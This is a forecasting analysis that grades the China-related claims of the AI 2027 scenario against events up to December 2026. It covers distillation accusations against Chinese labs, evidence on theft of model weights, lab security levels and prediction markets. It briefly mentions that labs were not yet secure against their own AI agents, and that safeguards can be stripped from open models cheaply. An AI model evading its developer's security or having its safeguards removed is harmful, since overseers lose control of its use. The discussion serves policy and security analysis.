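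If Tang meant that a Chinese model would match the best American model of the day, he was clearly wrong as of early December. Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.4, scored 42 on the revised Artificial Analysis index, 23 points behind the leader. If he meant Fable 5's level in June, it is less certain that he was wrong, because K3 came close on one index and Chinese models have improved since. A fair check would be to run Fable 5 and the best Chinese model of December on the same private tests.

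### What a short lag says about coordination

The six-month gap in *AI 2027* is close to what CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. But in the scenario, that gap occurs before the state's merger of Chinese AI companies has had much effect, so the match supports the scenario's picture of separate companies better than its forecast of the merger.

A follower can also be close without much compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every six months, a lab with half the leader's compute would be six months behind. DeepSeek, with about a thirty-sixth, would be two and a half years behind. The actual lag is shorter, so Chinese labs must be making up the difference in other ways. They read published research, learn from American releases which approaches work, use less compute to serve users, and distil American models, none of which requires the state to organise anything.

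The best Chinese model has also come from different companies over time. CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the best in April 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 followed in June, Kimi K3 beat it on hacking tests in July, and MiniMax led the Chinese models in December. These rankings come from different tests, so the exact order is uncertain. CAISI had already observed a growing number of Chinese companies at the domestic frontier in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking. Competition is the simpler explanation for this pattern, though companies that secretly shared everything could also take turns releasing the best model.

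A longer lag wouldn't rule out coordination either, since a merger could disrupt research for months before it helped. The size of training runs would be better evidence of coordination. If a Chinese lab trained a model with several times as much compute as it owned or rented, someone else must have supplied the chips, and the state would be an obvious candidate.

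## Evidence on access to frontier model weights

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the American leaders, apparently without the weights of a leading American model. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing frontier weights. There is much better evidence of other kinds of copying. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about chips and data centres, and in September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models.

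### Reasons to expect theft

RAND published its report on protecting model weights in 2024, so its judgements about the labs' defences are now out of date, but its list of possible attacks has aged better. The list includes an attack if RAND found a real example of it, most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

The study drew on interviews with 32 people, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The experts estimated how feasible each attack would be for attackers of different strength. Most of them rated only a minority of the attacks, and the published scores are rough averages. This method is good for showing whether a capable state has ways into a lab, but it can't show how likely China is to try in a particular year or to succeed.

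AI labs can't simply disconnect the computers that hold a model's weights to protect them, because customers expect the model to be online all the time. But most people who work with a model never need to copy its weights, so a lab can give them tools that run the model without exposing them.

American labs reveal little about which attackers they could stop. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker points out the labs' levels on RAND's scale aren't public. The speaker also says some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, although this was likely to become rarer.

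In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, aimed at protecting the model's weights from criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. Its policy did not cover protection against state programmes that specifically target the company, the kind of attack most scenarios assume.

The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest security level on RAND's scale, appeared in 2026, but its publication doesn't mean that any lab meets it. A determined Chinese operation could therefore plausibly have stolen frontier model weights in 2025 or 2026, though this is a judgement about opportunity and not evidence that a theft occurred.

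### Known leaks and thefts

RAND reports that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. The weights of Meta's LLaMA spread online in March 2023, after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed a customer's employee. RAND attributes neither leak to a state.

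In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum in 2023 and taken details of the company's research. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company believed the hacker was a private individual.

The case of Linwei Ding has a clearer link to China. Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The department does not mention model weights among the stolen material.

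While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. Prosecutors showed that he intended to benefit two entities that the Chinese government controls. American law doesn't require proof that a foreign government ordered the espionage, so the verdict doesn't show that Chinese intelligence recruited him.

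| Case | What left the company | Known role of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | None |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Research discussions | None |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights | None |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Trade secrets, including chip designs and details of data-centre software | Ding sought state support and meant to benefit state entities |

Ding's case shows that one insider could collect valuable secrets for almost a year and keep his job. It is weaker evidence that an insider could take weights, because a few thousand pages are far easier to move unnoticed than a file of several terabytes.

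### What the absence of a confirmed theft shows

A theft of weights could stay secret for years. The company might not notice it or want to tell its customers, the US government might classify the case, and the thief would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that China has already stolen frontier weights, and a 30% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. The chance of a theft that is still secret is 20% × 70%, or 14%, and the chance of no theft is 80%. Since no theft has become public, the probability that one has happened is 14/94, or about 15%. If the chance of a theft becoming public were 90% instead of 30%, that probability would be about 2%. How much the lack of a public case should lower the forecaster's estimate therefore depends on how often they think such thefts become public, and there are too few known cases to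 calculate that rate.

The behaviour of the Chinese labs is more revealing. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that already had the weights would have little need to do this, so the campaign is good evidence that MiniMax didn't have them. It doesn't rule out the possibility that an intelligence service has a copy it hasn't shared. It also has little bearing on *AI 2027*, which sets its fictional theft of Agent-2 in February 2027.

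### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. After "The soup was", for example, it might give "hot" 60%, "cold" 30% and "salty" 10%. In the original form of distillation, from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a student model learns to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the student gives it *q<sub>i</sub>*, training reduces the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>* log(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*q<sub>i</sub>*), which is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same.

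Someone who queries a rival's model usually sees only the finished text, such as "hot", and trains the student model to predict that text as if a human expert had written it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's distillation as a form of synthetic data. Each answer gives the student less information than in the original method, because it doesn't show that the teacher model ranked "cold" second.

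A teacher model can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. The student can find solutions the teacher never produced, so it may surpass the teacher at some tasks.

### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs:

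| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched other activity to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published these conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its attribution.

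If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the three campaigns together would have produced about 32 billion tokens, a small amount compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But a model learns far more per token from a stronger model's worked solutions than from ordinary web pages, and labs use such solutions mostly in the later stages of training, which need much less text.

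According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, OpenAI has also accused specific Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and Google has described similar activity without naming anyone. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute cited the committee's 2025 conclusion that DeepSeek had very probably used OpenAI's models unlawfully to create R1.

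In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned federal agencies in a memo that actors based mostly in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). On 22 July, he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz (2026)).

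On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that, according to the agencies, Moonshot distilled 18 American models and DeepSeek used versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

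The intelligence agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop summarises their view as tacit encouragement without direction. So even on the American account, this is not a state-run operation. The six companies each query the same American models, which also makes them look more like competitors than parts of a merged project, since a merged project would need to collect the answers only once. Other Chinese developers can still benefit by distilling from whichever company succeeds first, as CNAS points out. If that company's model is open-weight, they can do this without an agreement or a state order.

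The House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee investigated Chinese open-weight models and found in November that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They added that American companies help supply training data. The committees drew on the September advisory, so their finding does not independently confirm it.

### China's replies

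China's commerce ministry first replied after the accusation against Moonshot, when a spokesperson said the claims had no evidence or legal basis and accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

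DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Some evidence supports the ministry's counter-accusation. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). However, Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and says the Chinese labs broke its terms of service.

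The ministry also argues that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to be copies. Moonshot released K3 about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Five weeks is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so most of K3's capabilities can't have come from Fable 5. But Moonshot could have used Fable 5 in the last stages of training and older American models earlier.

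Chinese publications make a blanket denial hard to accept. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how Chinese researchers distil leading models, in some cases without permission. The researchers mainly want to reproduce the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially expensive to develop.

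### How much distillation helps

Calling the American answers "the core" of the Chinese labs' strategy is a claim about how much worse their models would be without them. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the answers and once without, which only the Chinese labs could do for their own models. The American agencies and Anthropic have evidence of how much the labs collected, but that doesn't show how much worse the models would be without it.

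Imitation probably works less well on long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that developers now train frontier models largely by reinforcement learning, and that copying the visible behaviour of such a model degrades badly over many steps. Suppose a student model trained to copy a teacher model makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps. It completes 10 steps without a serious mistake 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. The teacher's answers mostly show what to do when nothing has gone wrong, so the student gets little practice at recovering from mistakes.

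This fits the measurements, in which Chinese models trail American ones by less on short questions than on long tasks. But a shortage of chips for reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern.

Kratsios wrote in April that secretly distilled models don't match the original's full performance. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further in September and said that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distil. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that Kratsios's claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Bessent's argument assumes that a distilled model can only copy its teacher. A lab that combines several teacher models with its own reinforcement learning isn't limited to matching them, although it may still lack the compute to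 take the lead.

Cutting off access to American models would probably hurt independent start-ups most. According to Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, labs that rely on distilling them would likely suffer a temporary setback, while large companies such as ByteDance would have less trouble because they have plenty of their own data. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. A Chinese lab could therefore continue distilling without querying Claude or ChatGPT, though from somewhat weaker teachers.

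Epoch AI argues in an essay that labs with the most compute have made most of the important discoveries, and that there is no reason to expect labs with less compute to find new methods faster. That makes access to the leading labs' ideas or outputs more valuable to the labs behind them. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so it can't fully replace compute.

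Distillation very likely shortens the Chinese lag, but no public evidence shows by how many months. Forecasts that the lag would double without distillation, or stay the same, are mostly guesses.

### What stolen weights would add

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | All of them, including ones the thief hasn't thought to test | Those the student has practised, often in weaker form |
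| Further training | None before first use | The student still has to train |
| Unreleased models | Within reach | Out of reach |
| Safeguards | The thief can remove them | The student may never acquire them |
| Monitoring | The developer can't see or stop the use | The developer can detect and block accounts |
| Later versions | Each needs a new theft | Available as long as access lasts |

The thief can also see every output probability and reasoning step that the company hides from customers. That would allow distillation in its original form, for instance to make a smaller model that runs on weaker chips. A lab could also train the stolen model further for its own purposes and use it to speed up research.

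The third row matters most for scenarios in which a lab keeps its best model in-house, because outsiders can't distil that model and its weights become a more attractive target for spies. CNAS warns that American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights, but distillation now gets around those defences because it doesn't require access to the weights. More distillation is therefore not a sign that the labs' security against theft is poor.

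Stolen weights also become outdated. As with the fictional theft in *AI 2027*, a stolen copy would bring China roughly level with the frontier at first, but China would stay level only if it had the compute and skill to build on it, or could steal the next model too.

### American limits on access

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In 2026 it tightened checks on the accounts of students, security researchers and start-ups, which distillers had exploited. That year it also began sharing signs of distillation with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities.

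The strictest limits apply to the strongest models. In April Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and the White House then introduced what ChinaTalk describes as a de facto system of licensing or approval before release. The system was mainly meant to control hacking abilities, but it also delays Chinese access. Chinese users can get around a restriction on Chinese customers if they pass as customers from elsewhere, but they can reach a model in closed release only through its partners.

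US law on distillation is less clear. By May 2026 a US House committee had unanimously approved a bill on distillation, but Anthropic was still asking Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that a prosecutor couldn't rely on existing law. After the release of Kimi K3, officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese companies. Nearly 200 American start-ups urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to the Chinese commerce ministry.

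Mythos Preview offers a partial test of whether holding a model back preserves the lead. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That was five months after Mythos Preview's limited release, about the usual lag. Zhipu may have caught up without distilling Mythos Preview. The test is only partial, though, because Zhipu could have learned from Fable 5, Anthropic's restricted public version of a later Mythos model.

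### What open release gives away

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the Chinese nor the US government needs to steal them. Both militaries can download DeepSeek's models, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has already bought systems that use these models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. USCC describes a less direct benefit to Beijing, a feedback loop in which foreign developers adopt and improve Chinese models, which attracts more users. Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026.

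American companies also benefit from Chinese models. Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2, and DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work. According to Fortune, a million output tokens in July 2026 cost $15 for Kimi K3 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4, compared with $50 for Fable.

Criminals get the same access. The House committees estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. They also cite public reports that the attacker who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. One of ChinaTalk's analysts thinks that China's own state-owned companies, with their notoriously poor cybersecurity, could be among the first victims of attacks using a more powerful open model.

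### Beijing's access to unreleased Chinese models

As long as the labs publish their best models, the Chinese state has an advantage over foreign governments only between the end of training and release. How much it can do in that time depends on whether officials try to obtain the model and whether they are able to.

Chinese officials have a legal basis for demanding access to a lab's model weights. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law doesn't mention AI models, and there seems to be no public case of officials using it to obtain one, but a lab would still find it very hard to refuse. Anthropic's claim that the Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos is therefore plausible as a statement about the Party's power. First access would also require officials to know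 that the model existed and understand what it could do.

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese AI developers and regulators keep in regular informal contact, and a lab with a dangerous model would probably tell regulators to avoid a crackdown later. But the government doesn't appear to test new models for hacking or biological abilities.

This may change. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a vice minister of the economic planning agency, summarised Xi Jinping's position as managing risks and strengthening prevention. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang takes this to mean that Beijing expects regulators to act before a danger spreads. Her colleague Jordan points out that the benefits of open release, such as a better image abroad, are spread thinly across the government. The drawbacks fall on the security services, which don't want everyone to have powerful hacking tools and have the influence to object. The export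 controls that China drafted in October would let officials delay publication.

Labs also have a commercial reason to withhold weights, and some in China already keep their best models closed to earn more from them. If that continues, the Chinese state could, without merging any companies, gain access to models that no foreign government can download. Up to July 2026, however, Zhipu and Moonshot were still publishing the weights of models as strong as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Either officials hadn't tested the models before release, or they had found nothing they wanted to keep for themselves.

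## Scoring the assumptions against events

Several people and groups have compared *AI 2027* and similar forecasts with later events. Most find that AI is advancing at 65% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They base these scores on measures such as revenue, test results and computing power, and few have looked closely at the assumptions about China. *AI 2027*'s claims about Chinese chips and models have held up fairly well, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign of the merger it predicted.

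### The AI Futures Project's own grades

The AI Futures Project first graded the predictions in its *AI 2027* scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the quantitative predictions a pace multiplier, where 1 means exactly on schedule. If something takes six months in the scenario and eight months in reality, the multiplier is 0.75. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. But the best model scored 74.5% on a well-known coding test in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

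Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. To keep compute from dominating the result, the team averaged each category separately before combining the averages, which gave a pace of 58% to 66%. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The headline figure of 65% depends a good deal on the weight given to compute.

The February review covered only 2025 and did not grade the China claims. The team quoted the sentence that introduces DeepCent but commented only on how much AI was helping with coding.

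In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to project when AI would automate coding. Part of the increase may come from dropping some older predictions from the list, including those about test scores in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025.

This time they did assess China, and they called the mid-2026 part of the scenario "more of a miss". They wrote that they weren't China experts, but would probably have heard if the Party had consolidated the country's AI projects and made acquiring compute a high priority. They were happier with the claim that Chinese models are six months behind. Epoch AI's index showed a gap of about four months, but they suspected the real gap was larger, because a four-month gap would have given China an equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview by August, and it apparently didn't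 have one. They also thought 12% was still a reasonable estimate of China's share of world compute, though they didn't have a good sense of the true figure.

Lifland and colleagues also rated the security of American labs below that in the scenario. By this point in the story, OpenBrain has reached level 3 on RAND's security scale. They doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents, though their protection of model weights might be better. If the labs are behind the scenario on security, a theft would be easier than it is in the story.

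By November the team was more worried about AI moving too fast. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributed a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI itself, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It added that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. This new forecast does not depend on a merger.

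### Outside graders

An early check by outsiders gave a higher score. In October 2025, six months after the scenario was published, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that events were about one month behind it, a multiplier of roughly 0.83. The AI Futures Project has since said that its own February grade was arguably too harsh. The team had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, so progress over the year looked smaller than it was.

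Johannes Haus, a consultant in Hamburg, runs the most systematic independent tracker. AI agents collect evidence on each prediction every week, and Haus approves any change of status himself. In April 2026 he had 53 predictions:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Haus counted the top three rows as successes, which makes 27 of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the predictions that nobody could test yet raises the rate to 61%, and also leaving out the "emerging" ones, for which the evidence is still thin, raises it to 87%. He noticed that predictions about security risks and government involvement were coming true earlier than predictions about the models' abilities. His April summary doesn't separate China from other subjects, so readers can't tell whether the China claims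 did better or worse than the rest.

By December the tracker had grown to 66 predictions. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Haus had put the pace at about 70% until a few weeks earlier. The magazine also checked the scenario and found it largely right about revenue, power use, data-centre spending, coding and hacking, but much weaker on how society would react to AI. A merger of Chinese companies is also a reaction to AI, so it belongs with the predictions that have done worst.

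### Scorecards for other forecasts

*Situational Awareness* has had at least three reviews. A scorecard from June 2026 lists three of the paper's predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction it marks wrong is that open models would fade and secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. According to the scorecard, the best Chinese open models are only three to six months behind, at a fraction of the price. One reader thought "wrong" was too strong because the best models are still closed and American.

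None of the eight entries covers Aschenbrenner's expectation that the Chinese state would mobilise huge resources for AI. A March 2026 evaluation, for which Claude did most of the analysis, also included little about China at first. One reader objected that Aschenbrenner's essay depended on an arms race and that none was visible. The evaluators agreed that they had underemphasised the subject and added a section on it. Another reader doubted that evidence of espionage would have come out by then, even if there had been a lot of espionage.

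The annual State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard within a year. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this as correct because Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first in July on Arena's web development leaderboard. The entry adds that this was a lead on one task, not overall or lasting supremacy.

The verdict fits the prediction's wording, which was lenient. The prediction gave Arena and Artificial Analysis as examples, and the best Chinese model was only twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index in December. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* identifies the open question as whether a Chinese lab can reach first place and hold it long enough to change how people see the race. No Chinese lab has done that on a broad test of ability.

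### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price indicates how likely traders think it is. On the play-money site Manifold, the market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* includes an answer directly about the merger, "CCP nationalizes AI Research". Its price was 13% in October 2025, when the market had 44 traders, and 9% in March 2026, when it had 61.

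The creator promised to avoid questions that nobody could resolve accurately. For other answers, the creator explained how to measure a company's revenue and what it would mean for AI to match a computer science degree, but did not specify what would count as nationalisation. If nationalisation requires state ownership, even the events of *AI 2027* might not count, because the state in that scenario takes command of research without buying the companies. If a large state investment is enough, some traders might count DeepSeek's last funding round.

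The 9% price is also rough. A trader who was certain in March that the answer was No could earn only about 10% in play money by betting on No and holding until the end of the year. Traders have little reason to correct such a price, so these markets often make unlikely events look slightly more likely than they are.

Another market has much clearer rules. Manifold's *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?* asks whether China's top leaders have come to see AGI as achievable and decisive by the end of 2026. It resolves Yes if at least three of these five tests are clearly satisfied:

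1. A national document sets a goal for AGI with a rough date.
2. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee describe AGI as likely and strategically transformative on at least three occasions.
3. The central government creates a major AGI programme or coordinating body.
4. An official document treats AGI as a separate category of risk and proposes specific controls.
5. The state mobilises major resources for AGI, for instance through a fund of at least 100 billion yuan or a merger of leading labs.

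Ten traders put the chance at 40% in December 2025. A year later, the answer looks like No. The Five-Year Plan gives no date for AGI, there is no known national AGI programme, and the central government's AI fund is only 60 billion yuan. At most two tests could be met unless Beijing announces something in the last weeks of the year.

Under these rules, a merger counts only if officials justify it by the need to secure or control AGI, and even then it satisfies just one test. Beijing could combine all the labs in the name of industrial efficiency and the market would still resolve No.

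Questions about companies and technology have been easier to settle. On Metaculus, 158 forecasters gave an 83% chance of Yes to *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which opened in May 2023 and resolved Yes a year later. Metaculus forecasters also expected the United States to have 64% of the world's AI computing performance at the start of 2028, with a range of 54% to 78%. That forecast implies a limit on China's share but doesn't show how China would divide it.

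A question with a numerical threshold can still be hard to resolve. Another market on Manifold asks whether anyone will carry out a training run of more than 10^26 calculations in China by the end of 2026. An automated trader estimated the probability at about 75% and bought shares, saying that DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model had each used 15% to 30% of that amount. By the figures in the same comment, DeepSeek-V3 had used only about 3%. The draft export controls use the same threshold, so Chinese companies may soon have to report training runs of this size to the commerce ministry, but the ministry wouldn't have to disclose them to anyone else.

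### The China claims in AI 2027

The table covers what *AI 2027* has happening in China around mid-2026, with compute in H100-equivalents.

| Claim for mid-2026 | Evidence up to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China has 3 million units, or 12% of the world's AI compute | Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply about 1.9 million units, close to the scenario's path, but only 8.5% of the world total | Partly met |
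| Chinese chips supply just over half of the country's new compute | Huawei has become China's largest source by rated speed, but its exact share of new compute is uncertain | Partly met |
| Smugglers bring in 450,000 units in a year | Epoch AI estimates 480,000 for 2025, with wide uncertainty | Met, on the central estimate |
| The best Chinese models are six months behind | CAISI's tests put Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, six months behind | Met |
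| China's top leader commits to nationalising AI research | No public statement or order, though he could have decided in private | Cannot be known |
| The companies start sharing their research secrets | They publish a lot, but there is no known order to share secrets, and they still compete for customers and staff | Not met |
| One collective uses almost half of China's AI compute | DeepSeek has at most about 7%, and no other project is known to come near half | Not met |
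| The state creates a Centralized Development Zone at Tianwan | No such zone is known. The large site at Horinger belongs to Huawei | Not met |
| More than 80% of new chips go to the zone | Several companies still buy and rent their own chips | Not met |
| Chinese spies prepare to steal an American model's weights | No confirmed theft, and preparations would be secret | Cannot be known |

The smuggling claim has also held up in its details. In *AI 2027*, smugglers bring in about 60,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that GB200 and GB300 chips had reached at least two Chinese data centres with links to Megaspeed, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The report shows that the newest chips were reaching China, but it doesn't confirm the quantity.

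Adding up the verdicts would be misleading. The four claims marked "not met" all follow from the leader's decision to nationalise, so they amount to one large error. If he had made that decision in June, most of them might have come true together.

The scenario's correct forecast of the gap was mostly a forecast of no change, since Chinese labs were already thought to be about six months behind when it appeared. Someone who assumed in April 2025 that the gap would stay the same and the companies would stay separate would have been right about both, but would have missed the growth in smuggling. On state coordination, that simple forecast has so far been more accurate than the scenario.

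The steps that *AI 2027* sets for the end of 2026, such as sharing model weights and sending over 90% of new chips to the zone, weren't visible in early December either. Two companies might be able to exchange weights secretly, but people would probably notice if the whole industry redirected its chips.

### Whether the merger is only late

A supporter of the scenario could reply that everything is running late, including the merger. The scenario has the merger beginning in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. Dividing those 15 months by a pace multiplier of 0.75 gives 20 months, so the merger should begin in December 2026. A multiplier of 0.65 gives about 23 months, or March 2027.

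By the same calculation, the theft of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model later in the story comes 22 months after publication, and the committee's decision on whether to keep using Agent-4 comes 30 months after.

| Pace multiplier | Merger begins | Theft of Agent-2 | Committee's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as written) | July 2026 | February 2027 | October 2027 |
| 0.9 | August 2026 | April 2027 | January 2028 |
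| 0.75 | December 2026 | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| 0.7 | January 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.65 | March 2027 | January 2028 | February 2029 |

If this reasoning is right, it is too early to rule out the merger. Suppose a forecaster began with a 20% chance that the merger would come on this slower schedule, and considered the four multipliers below 1 equally likely. By early December only the August date has clearly passed, so the forecaster should lower the 20% to about 16%. If nothing has happened by April 2027, all four dates will have passed and this version of the forecast will have failed. A merger could still happen for other reasons, or stay secret for a few months.

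This reasoning is doubtful, though, because the multiplier mostly summarises American revenue, test scores, compute and research speed, and doesn't measure anything about Chinese politics. A slow year for coding tests has no obvious effect on when China's leaders meet or what they decide. A decision to carry out a merger also isn't a quantity that grows gradually, so a figure of 75% of predicted AI progress can't be applied to it.

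In the story, the General Secretary acts because hawks convince him that China is falling behind. The timing should therefore depend on how Beijing sees its position, not on the speed of AI in general. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017, as China's view of its technological and economic strength has changed. In the summer of 2026, Chinese leaders had reasons to feel confident, since Kimi K3 had tied with one of the best American models in a popular ranking. By December, the measured gap between Chinese and American models was growing again. If it keeps growing, the case for a merger could become stronger than it was in June.

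The Chinese parts of the scenario were generally on schedule. The predicted performance lag was about right in mid-2026, and smuggling and the number of chips were close to schedule. If those conditions were enough to cause a merger, it should have begun roughly on time. If the merger is merely delayed, it must depend on something else that has been slow to develop. The most plausible cause is the leadership's belief in AGI, but nobody has measured that.

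The answer also depends on the measure. By AI's contribution to research speed, November 2026 was five months ahead of the scenario, equivalent to April 2027. By that measure, the merger and the theft of Agent-2 are both long overdue. The estimates also change over time. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that members of the AI 2027 team moved their forecasts for superhuman coding later during 2025, then earlier in the first months of 2026. A forecaster could move the merger's due date with each such revision and never admit a mistake.

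Political forecasts sometimes come true late. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The prediction had not come true a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Reviewing its record, the State of AI Report (2026) says that a one-year limit penalises early predictions, "and it should". The example supports the idea that a merger could still happen. It does not support calculating the date from AI progress, because the delay depended on decisions in Washington.

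### Why graders disagree

Graders can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether China has "woken up", as *AI 2027* puts it in the title of its mid-2026 chapter. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is already a top priority within an increasingly centralised system of technology planning. He points to state-backed institutes such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. A grader who agrees with him might say that China woke up years earlier than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project looked for a consolidation of companies and concluded that China hadn't woken up yet. Neither reading is absurd, because one tests for a national priority and the other for a forced merger.

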